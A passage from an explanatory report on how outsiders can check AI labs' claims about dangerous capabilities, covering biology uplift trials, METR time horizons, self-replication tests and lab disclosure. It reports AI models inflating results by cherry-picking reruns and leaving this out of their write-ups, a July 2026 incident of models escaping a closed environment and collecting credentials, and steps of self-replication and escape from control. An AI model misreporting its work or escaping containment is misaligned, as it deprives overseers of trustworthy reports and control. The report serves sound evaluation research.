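Marcus seems right on the main point, though. OpenAI's footnote suggests that GPT-4 improved people's answers, and the correction made this look less certain than it was. OpenAI acknowledged that standard statistical methods aim to avoid false alarms, while missing a real danger may be much worse. But "mild" is a fair description of a gain of less than one point on a ten-point scale, and the study didn't test whether anyone could carry out the work. Challenging the result cost almost nothing because Marcus needed only the published table and footnote.

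### What Anthropic reported, and what it withheld

Anthropic later ran its own trials for new models. In the 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4, it asked participants to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The trial contributed to the decision to add stronger safeguards.

Ho and Berg couldn't work out what the results meant. Anthropic had said that a fivefold improvement over the internet-only group would indicate significant additional risk, but that group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%. This might make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores or the marking scheme. Publishing the range would almost certainly reveal nothing dangerous, though publishing the marking scheme might.

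Later trials involved experts. Anthropic reported that biologists with PhDs who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as an internet-only group on a written virology task. The system card for Mythos Preview also reported significant gains for experts, although none of their plans was fully workable. These results suggest that AI helps experts with planning more than it did in 2024. But outsiders can't redo the analysis as Marcus did unless a lab publishes enough of the scores.

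### From the screen to the laboratory

In February 2026, two studies of models from about the same period produced very different results. The first was by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices computer-based problems from eight question sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

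However, the models often did better alone than with a novice's help. A person can do well on tasks like these by copying the model's answer, so the trial partly measured the same thing as a question set. The sample was also less varied than it sounds, because ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks.

Laboratory work is different because someone has to carry out the advice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an early pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with just ten participants. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 completed a harmless three-day task on the first try, compared with one of the five with only the internet. The paper gives totals of four and three after a second try, but it describes only one more person in the internet-only group succeeding on that try, which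 would make the group's total two. Experts also helped people who got stuck. The pilot was useful for learning how to run such a trial, but it couldn't show whether AI helped.

### 153 novices in a real laboratory

The second February study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was much larger. It reports a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, with 153 participants who had almost no laboratory experience. The trial randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access only to the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

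Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials chosen for safety. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The judges didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no sign that AI helped people complete all three tasks, but the interval is wide enough that AI could have more than doubled their chances.

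The secondary results were more favorable to AI:

- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (*p* = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average.
- Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures for that task were 79.7% and 62.5% (*p* = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because leaving out people who dropped out can make the groups less comparable.
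- The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- An analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results.

Together, the results suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help. Participants seem to have agreed, since both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, and people with AI found it less helpful by the end than in the second week.

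Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Forecasts put success on the core tasks at 27% with AI and 12% without it. Both forecasts were too high, so even the novices working without AI found the tasks harder than expected.

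This result doesn't check any one lab's claim, because participants could switch freely between three companies' models. The trial also wasn't entirely independent of the labs, since their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped pay for it and had a seat on the advisory board that authorized publication. But Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance and published their analysis code, which would have made it hard to change the result quietly.

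### A second look at the transcripts

Many people took the result to mean that hands-on skill was the main barrier. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND tested that explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task.

In the AI group, only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method on their last try, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. The original analysis compared the same 12 successes with the 56 people who had requested the right materials, which gave a success rate of 21% and made the laboratory work look like the main problem. But many of the 56 had also requested extra materials, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones.

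The models had often given wrong advice at this stage, which was done entirely at a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. It might not if the 29 people who chose correctly were also better in the laboratory. The reanalysis wasn't fully independent, since one of its researchers had helped with the original trial. Still, it corrected an important part of the original account without a new trial, which was possible only because Active Site had kept detailed records and shared them.

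In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn more generally against relying on inexperience for security. The evidence on laboratory uplift is still mixed, according to the September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models.

### How many people a trial needs

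Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A standard formula gives the rough number of people needed in each group. If the success rate is *p*₁ without AI and *p*₂ with it, then

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

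The 7.85 corresponds to the usual standard of a 5% risk of a false alarm when AI has no effect and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The table shows how many participants and how much money are needed to detect a doubling, assuming the Active Site trial's average cost of about $12,400 per participant.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group | Total people | Rough cost |
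|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 | 4,632 | $58 million |
| 5% | 10% | 432 | 864 | $10.7 million |
| 10% | 20% | 197 | 394 | $4.9 million |
| 20% | 40% | 79 | 158 | $2.0 million |
| 30% | 60% | 40 | 80 | $1.0 million |

When success rates are low, halving the rate roughly doubles the number of people a trial needs. At the 6.6% success rate that Hong and colleagues saw in the internet group, a trial would need about 636 people, four times as many as they had.

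The cost estimates for the larger trials are probably too high, because some expenses, such as designing the tasks, don't grow with the number of people. If half of the $1.9 million was fixed, a trial with 864 people would cost about $6.3 million. A government or a group of labs could afford that, but most academics couldn't. A trial that compared two labs' models separately would need a third group, and many more people if the difference between the models was small.

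Researchers can save money by choosing an easier task, but only up to a point. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, to leave plenty of room for improvement. That works if AI has a huge effect, but the trial will probably not detect an effect that only doubles a tiny success rate. A task that 20% to 30% of people can complete without AI is a better compromise, though it may be less like the dangerous work the trial is meant to represent.

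Measuring partial progress also helps, because people who never finish then contribute information too. In the Active Site trial, the intermediate steps showed a much clearer pattern than the nine complete successes did. But it is harder to say what partial progress means for risk when the novice still fails to finish.

### Obstacles that money doesn't remove

Some details are too dangerous to share. OpenAI kept its tasks and marking scheme private, ran background checks on participants and had them sign confidentiality agreements. It also limited the number of participants, partly because every trial exposes more people to information about biological threats. Using a larger sample to settle the argument with Marcus would have exposed even more people.

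Laboratory trials also need ethics board approval, safety training and supervision. Researchers rightly use harmless substitutes for dangerous materials, but this makes it debatable how well the results apply to real weapons. Hong and colleagues also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, while an attacker would have to find or build one.

Safeguards can distort a trial just as they distort a hacking score, as RAND found when one of its chatbots kept refusing questions.

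Trials with people are also slow. Righetti says it took four people more than a year to set up and run the Active Site trial, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. The results appeared six months after the last session. By then, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, but the newest Anthropic model in the trial was Opus 4.1.

Righetti therefore suggests running large trials about every six months and using question sets to check the models released in between. This seems the most practical plan, although the gap between the two February studies shows how badly a question set can predict laboratory results. Righetti adds that the plan works only when an AI lab can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. That rules out open-weight models, which the lab can't recall.

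Claims about experts are even harder to replicate. Testing Anthropic's judgment that Mythos Preview doesn't significantly help expert-backed teams build novel weapons would require a trial with such teams. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before, and the research itself could be dangerous.

### What journalists have tried

Most journalists have reported on other people's tests. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, draws on interviews with outside experts whom OpenAI had invited to try early versions of GPT-4. One of them, Lauren Kahn, found the detailed, step-by-step answers slightly new but not very alarming. Nobody had rigorously compared GPT-4 with other ways of finding the same information, so the interviews couldn't show whether GPT-4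 gave people an advantage.

When OpenAI published its 2024 study, Semafor collected the press reaction, including Gizmodo's suggestion that the company wanted to calm politicians. The suspicion was reasonable, but Marcus's rereading of the numbers was a better check. Jia and colleagues say that recent coverage, including a *New York Times* article in April 2026, has revived the argument about uplift.

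A journalist can also put dangerous questions to a chatbot and ask experts to judge the answers. This is cheap and can show that a product's safeguards have failed, but measuring uplift requires a comparison group, and the journalist can't responsibly publish the answers for others to check. A newsroom would usually do better to ask a lab how many people were in its trial, how the comparison group did, and what the highest possible score was.

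## Autonomy: time horizons, self-replication and AI research

Claims about autonomy concern how long a task a model can finish without help, whether it could copy itself to other computers, and whether it can do AI research. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. METR publishes much of its data, so outsiders can check its calculations and use them to judge labs' claims.

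### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR starts with software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can grade. It pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the human time is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4.

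METR then gives the model six attempts at each task, about a thousand in all, and fits a curve to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds and *t* is the task's human time. The number *α* reflects the model's ability, and *β* reflects how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is

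*t* = 2^(*α*/*β*)

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. If *β* were 0.7, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which models usually finish several times faster. The model has even odds across such tasks as a group, not on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the work, such as a freelancer. An employee who already knew the code would often be quicker.

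### What outsiders can recompute

METR's analysis code and raw results are public, so anyone with a laptop can refit the curve. Outsiders can't rerun the whole test because METR keeps some of the tasks private. If they had the tasks, they could probably afford to run them. AISI paid an average of $10 per attempt on its long hacking tasks, and at that rate a thousand attempts would cost about $10,000. METR says the attempts should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated.

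METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than a version of METR's did. For some older models, their horizon estimates fell outside METR's margins of error. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

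They also found that repeated attempts at a task give a tester less information than independent attempts would. If the attempts were independent, a model would pass every attempt or fail every attempt at about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%. A tester who wants a more precise horizon should therefore usually add tasks instead of attempts.

METR treats the human times as exact, even though only a few people attempted each task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons themselves would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 10-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 4 to 23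 hours.

METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and accounting for them raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the strongest people attempted the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias without more data from METR.

AI wrote almost all the code for that analysis, so this kind of check now costs very little. Both recalculations suggest that METR's growth rate is more reliable than its time-horizon estimate for any one model.

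### How task choice and token limits move the result

METR's own time-horizon estimates changed when it updated its tasks in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228, and switched to different testing software (METR, 2026). Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but some changed a lot.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
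|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Time-horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to chance. The software had a smaller effect, although o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software.

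A lab could also lengthen its model's horizon by training it on the subjects that the test tasks cover. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from hacking contests. Training on such contests could therefore lengthen a model's horizon without making it much better at other long tasks. The larger set makes this harder, but the best models' scores still depend heavily on just 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

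Lyptus Research, a small Australian nonprofit, applied METR's time-horizon method to hacking. *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) describes an earlier estimate by Lyptus's founder, Sean Peters, who used five benchmarks and one attempt per task and put the horizon of the best models of June 2025 at six minutes. Lyptus's later study added ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached about three hours with 2 million tokens per attempt, and that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

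The token limit made a large difference. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when Lyptus reran its failed tasks with a higher limit of 10 million tokens. Part of that increase may come from the retry rather than the extra tokens, because a model that succeeds only some of the time will pass some failed tasks on a second attempt. A fairer comparison would rerun the successful tasks too. Still, a horizon is hard to interpret without its token limit.

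Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that small grants funded this work. So a small group can apply the method to a new field, at least while the tasks take hours rather than days. The method also works only if the time a task takes humans predicts how hard it is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between the two for questions about videos, so a time horizon would mean little there.

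### Horizons longer than a day

On November 20, 2026, METR published results on a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The best model of March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

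METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Opus 4.6, which had an estimated 50% time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model passes almost every task, the estimate depends on a few of the longest ones, and one more success or failure can change it greatly. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

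Longer tasks with automatic grading solve only part of the problem, because much of AI research has no answer that a program can check. METR therefore asked models to design new evaluations and had its staff judge them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests come closer to measuring the judgment that research requires, but an outsider who repeats them with different judges could get a different result.

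METR has also had trouble measuring how much AI speeds up real work. In its trial, software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method now unreliable because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. The trial therefore missed some of the work where AI helps most. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures how much they got done.

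### Why human times cost the most

A model can attempt a day-long task for a modest sum, but a person has to be paid for the whole day. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 new tasks that each take 32 hours. Timing two people on each would take

50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours

of specialist work and could easily cost over $1 million. Six model attempts at each task would cost $30,000 even at $100 per attempt. Only successful human attempts produce a usable time, so each failure can waste most of a working week.

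METR can reuse the human completion times it collects for every model it tests, which spreads the cost. But the tasks don't stay useful for long. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon would grow in a year to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that long would take about 27,000 hours, roughly 14 years of full-time work for one person.

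Testers have saved money mostly by estimating how long tasks take humans instead of measuring it. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of tasks across the whole set had no valid human measurement. The estimates are least certain for the long tasks that now matter most.

*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes another way to save money. It estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then uses tasks with known human completion times to convert difficulty into hours. This could work well within the range of those known times. Nobody knows whether the relationship between difficulty and time holds beyond that range, and the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that it can change.

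### Can a model copy itself?

A model that could copy itself to other computers might keep running after its developer tried to shut it down. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI models could already replicate themselves. They tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, ten times each. Llama produced a separate working copy of itself in five attempts and Qwen in nine.

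The researchers gave the models a lot of help. They built a scaffold that let each model plan, run commands and read the results. They gave it access to its own parameters and told it to replicate itself. The copy didn't have to leave computers the researchers provided.

Critics saw this as routine system administration, because the task amounted to finding some files, copying them and starting a program. A model escaping from a lab would also have to get its parameters past the lab's security, pay for or steal computing power, and keep running while people tried to stop it. The Fudan experiment tested none of these steps. In a 2025 follow-up, the group reported that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. This makes the original result more believable, but it also supports the critics' view that the task was easy.

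The claim is unusually cheap to check. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so an outsider could rent two large graphics processors for a few dollars an hour. The dispute was really about whether the test should be called "self-replication", not whether the models had made the copies.

AISI tried to settle that with *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, which splits the ability into 86 tasks in 20 families. AISI used it to test five leading models.

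| Part | What the models could do | Where they struggled |
|---|---|---|
| Getting resources | Rent computers from cloud companies | Passing identity checks |
| Getting the parameters out | Succeed against simple security | Stronger security |
| Copying onto new computers | Write programs that spread themselves | Setting up reliable copies of the agent |
| Staying there | Complete some of the steps | Keeping an agent running for long periods |

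The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. This measure is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts has about a 50% chance of at least one success in ten. AISI concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

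Splitting the ability into parts shows which ones a model lacks, but the results for each part can't simply be combined into a probability of escape. If a model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each of the four parts, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four about 6% of the time. But a real model might skip a step it was bad at, for example by stealing computing power instead of passing an identity check.

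In December 2025, AISI reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. It still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models got out of a closed environment and collected credentials. They weren't trying to copy themselves, so the incident doesn't show that they could have completed every step of self-replication, but it suggests that the 2025 results are a poor guide to what models can do now.

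### Rediscovering a human invention

Labs are more concerned about whether models can do AI research, and outsiders have tried some inventive tests of this. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers that the model has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each, cut off their internet access, and compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

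On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower, and at similar running times the figure fell to 15%. Most of that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Owen (2026), in the full report of the same name, puts Fable 5 at 2%, which the shorter account treats as no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. With ten runs of a useless method, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Anyone who had read only the write-ups would have overrated both models.

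The test also went out of date before Epoch AI had finished, because GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out and both seemed to have learned about SDPO in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up. Neither matched the original paper, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out research as well as thinking of ideas. But Epoch AI has used only one human invention so far, and models might do better or worse on another.

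### Two papers and their authors

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested more open-ended work. They asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have found the answers online or learned them in training. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers.

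The agents did all the engineering without human help. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within a day, often because of tests on poor or made-up data. They also stopped with more than half of their budget for model fees unspent, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it. When their own AI reviewers found problems, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying something else. The team spent over a hundred hours reading logs to work this out.

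Two failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. The judges also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They also acknowledge that some members of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon automate research, though the team included people who disagreed. A reader added that the test measured the scaffold along with the model, so a better scaffold might have prevented the wasted budget.

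The detailed account of what went wrong is more useful than the two verdicts. It would be stronger with a comparison group, such as researchers new to the topic who were given the same question and six days to work on it. If experts also rejected most of those researchers' papers, the agents' failure would look less serious.

### OpenAI's 46%

OpenAI has published more favorable internal figures. *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. In September, OpenAI had announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern".

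The company defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so an agent could meet it whether it completes one such task in ten or nine in ten.

OpenAI's 46% figure can be true even though the agents failed in both outside tests. OpenAI's researchers gave agents short pieces of a larger project, while Epoch AI and Kirgis et al. asked them to do the whole project. People at OpenAI still choose the questions and judge the results, and the agents in the outside tests did both of these badly.

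The figure is harder to reconcile with METR's horizons. Public models succeed about half the time on METR tasks that take up to 27 hours, but OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of tasks that take two to four hours. The most likely reason is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear answers, while real research depends on knowing the project and on work that is hard to grade. If so, a time horizon measured in days overstates how much ordinary work a model can do alone.

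The rise from 23% to 46% might partly reflect a change in what researchers ask agents to do. For illustration, if researchers gave agents only the two kinds of work above, and 39% of the tasks were monitoring, the overall success rate would be 46%. If they learned what agents were good at and raised monitoring's share to 60%, the rate would rise to 57% without any improvement in the models.

To test OpenAI's figure, outsiders would need:

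- the rule for including tasks, especially whether it counts those that researchers abandoned or took back
- the number of tasks of each kind in March and in October
- the method for estimating how long a person would take, and a check of it against measured times
- the definition of "completed" and "without help", and whether a person or a model made the judgment
- the models, scaffolds, token budgets and number of retries
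- a random sample of tasks with full logs, for outside experts to grade

A sample of 200 tasks would give a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If each took an hour to review, one expert could finish in five weeks. Repeating the work would be much more expensive than reviewing it. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some used as much as $23,000.

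METR has already done a review of this kind at Anthropic, using internal evidence in October 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Newsroom America reports that METR put the possible effect on AI progress there at a factor of two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material, and it could share its main conclusions about risk freely. Readers therefore know that an outsider has seen the evidence and how much of it is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

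## What labs disclose, and the least that would make a claim checkable

Some disputes about dangerous-capability claims have dragged on because outsiders lacked money or access. Other disputes could have been settled with information somebody already had, such as the logs that would have shown whether the GPT-4 agent looked up its attacks online. Several groups have reviewed labs' published reports to find out which facts labs usually omit.

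### Conclusions without reasons

In 2025, AI Lab Watch, a website that follows labs' safety practices, compared what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic concluded about their models with the test results they published as support. It argued that the results mostly didn't support the conclusions, because the companies rarely explained how they got from the results to the conclusions.

OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI concluded that its models were on the verge of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but didn't say why it thought they couldn't already do so. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no human scores to compare them with. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons, but not which results it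 based this on. OpenAI also said its models couldn't solve enough professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous. Its Deep Research agent had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say how many would be enough.

AI Lab Watch also argued that labs' tests made models look weaker than they were:

- Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set of tasks went from 5% to 100%.
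- Google DeepMind first gave its model a single attempt at its only AI-research test and reported a score of about 0.15. When it later allowed for several attempts, the score was about 0.72.
- On some AI-research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from a version of Claude that had scored 0.51 for METR. Anthropic's next version scored 0.24, so the gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models. Anthropic had warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but didn't explain why.

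AI Lab Watch admitted to cherry-picking these examples, so they don't show how large the typical error is. The complaint about missing reasons is stronger, since anyone can check the reports for them, and it still applies. For example, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview's effect on AI research mainly from everyday use, and outsiders can't tell what experience would have led to the opposite conclusion.

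### The STREAM checklist

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned complaints like these into a checklist for reports on chemical and biological question sets, with 28 questions in six groups. They consulted 23 experts, including some from the labs.

| Group | A typical question |
|---|---|
| Threat | Which results would show that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability? |
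| Construction and grading | How many questions are there, and who or what marks the answers? |
| Elicitation | Which version of the model did the lab test, and with which safeguards? |
| Performance | How many times did the lab run the test, and how uncertain is the score? |
| Baseline | How well did people do on the same questions? |
| Interpretation | What would have proved the lab's conclusion wrong? |

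STREAM grades how a lab reports a test, not the quality of the test itself, so a lab could get full marks for honestly describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that even a very detailed report may not let others rerun the test if the model, the scaffold or the questions are private.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti scored three reports from spring 2025. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. To guard against bias, two of them scored most tests separately, and the group sent its judgments to the companies for comment. At most 23 of the 28 questions can apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as the set about human markers and the set about AI markers.

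| What Reed and colleagues scored | Questions at least partly answered |
|---|---|
| The best answer to each question from any of the three reports | 16 of 23, including 8 fully |
| OpenAI's o3, laboratory protocols test | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3, long-form questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4, best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The gap between the first row and the others means labs could improve a lot by copying each other. Google DeepMind gave margins of error for its version of the Virology Capabilities Test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error. Copying wouldn't help with the seven questions that none of the reports answered, which include what a sample test question looks like, how the elicitation was done in full, and what would have proved the conclusion wrong.

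Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test when asked for a single right answer to each question, which suggests that o3 was no better. When SecureBio later used the harder select-all format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named its format but had not warned that it might hide progress.

Reed and colleagues also added the missing expert scores to Google DeepMind's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was roughly level with them on the other three. The comparison overstates the model's relative performance on the virology test, because the experts took the harder format. Still, readers would worry more if they knew the model was at or above expert level than if they knew only that it was better than the previous Gemini.

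Anthropic's report on Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but didn't show any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested factual recall or planning.

These scores probably make the industry look better than it was, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that published unusually detailed reports. In fairness to the labs, STREAM didn't exist when they wrote their reports.

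### Whether 2026 reports do better

The best way to find out would be to score the 2026 reports against STREAM in the same way, but no such study seems to exist. The other evidence is mixed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) describes public reporting on outside audits as inconsistent and cites analyses that found the quality of that reporting had declined. System cards often mention outside evaluators but give little detail about their methods.

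EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a database of benchmark results, shows a similar problem in AI testing generally. For 78% of its results, the publisher left out at least one setup detail needed to rerun the test. The most common omissions were the limit on output length and the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. Most of these benchmarks don't test dangerous capabilities, and labs may take more care with those that do.

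The big labs seem to explain their hacking tests better than they did in 2025. Anthropic described its scaffold and gave the number of attempts and the total cost for the OpenBSD search, and OpenAI said which access program Astra's exploit scores came from. There is less sign of progress on autonomy, since OpenAI published its 46% success rate for research tasks without the details needed to check it.

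NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, is developing reporting practices that would let people compare biological tests from different organizations (*AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, 2026). Labs and readers have often confused tests of a model, of a complete system, of its safeguards, and of the people who use it, and NTI wants reports to distinguish between them.

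### The minimum list

A shorter list of disclosures than STREAM's would be enough to make most claims checkable, but it also has to cover agents, which STREAM's first version wasn't designed for. Disclosing any one of these eleven items would have settled, or at least narrowed, a real dispute.

1. The exact checkpoint, and whether customers get the same one. People argued in spring 2026 about whether GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview, when two versions of Mythos Preview were going around under one name. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a paper on how to report tests, would also have labs say whether they tested earlier versions and kept the results to themselves.
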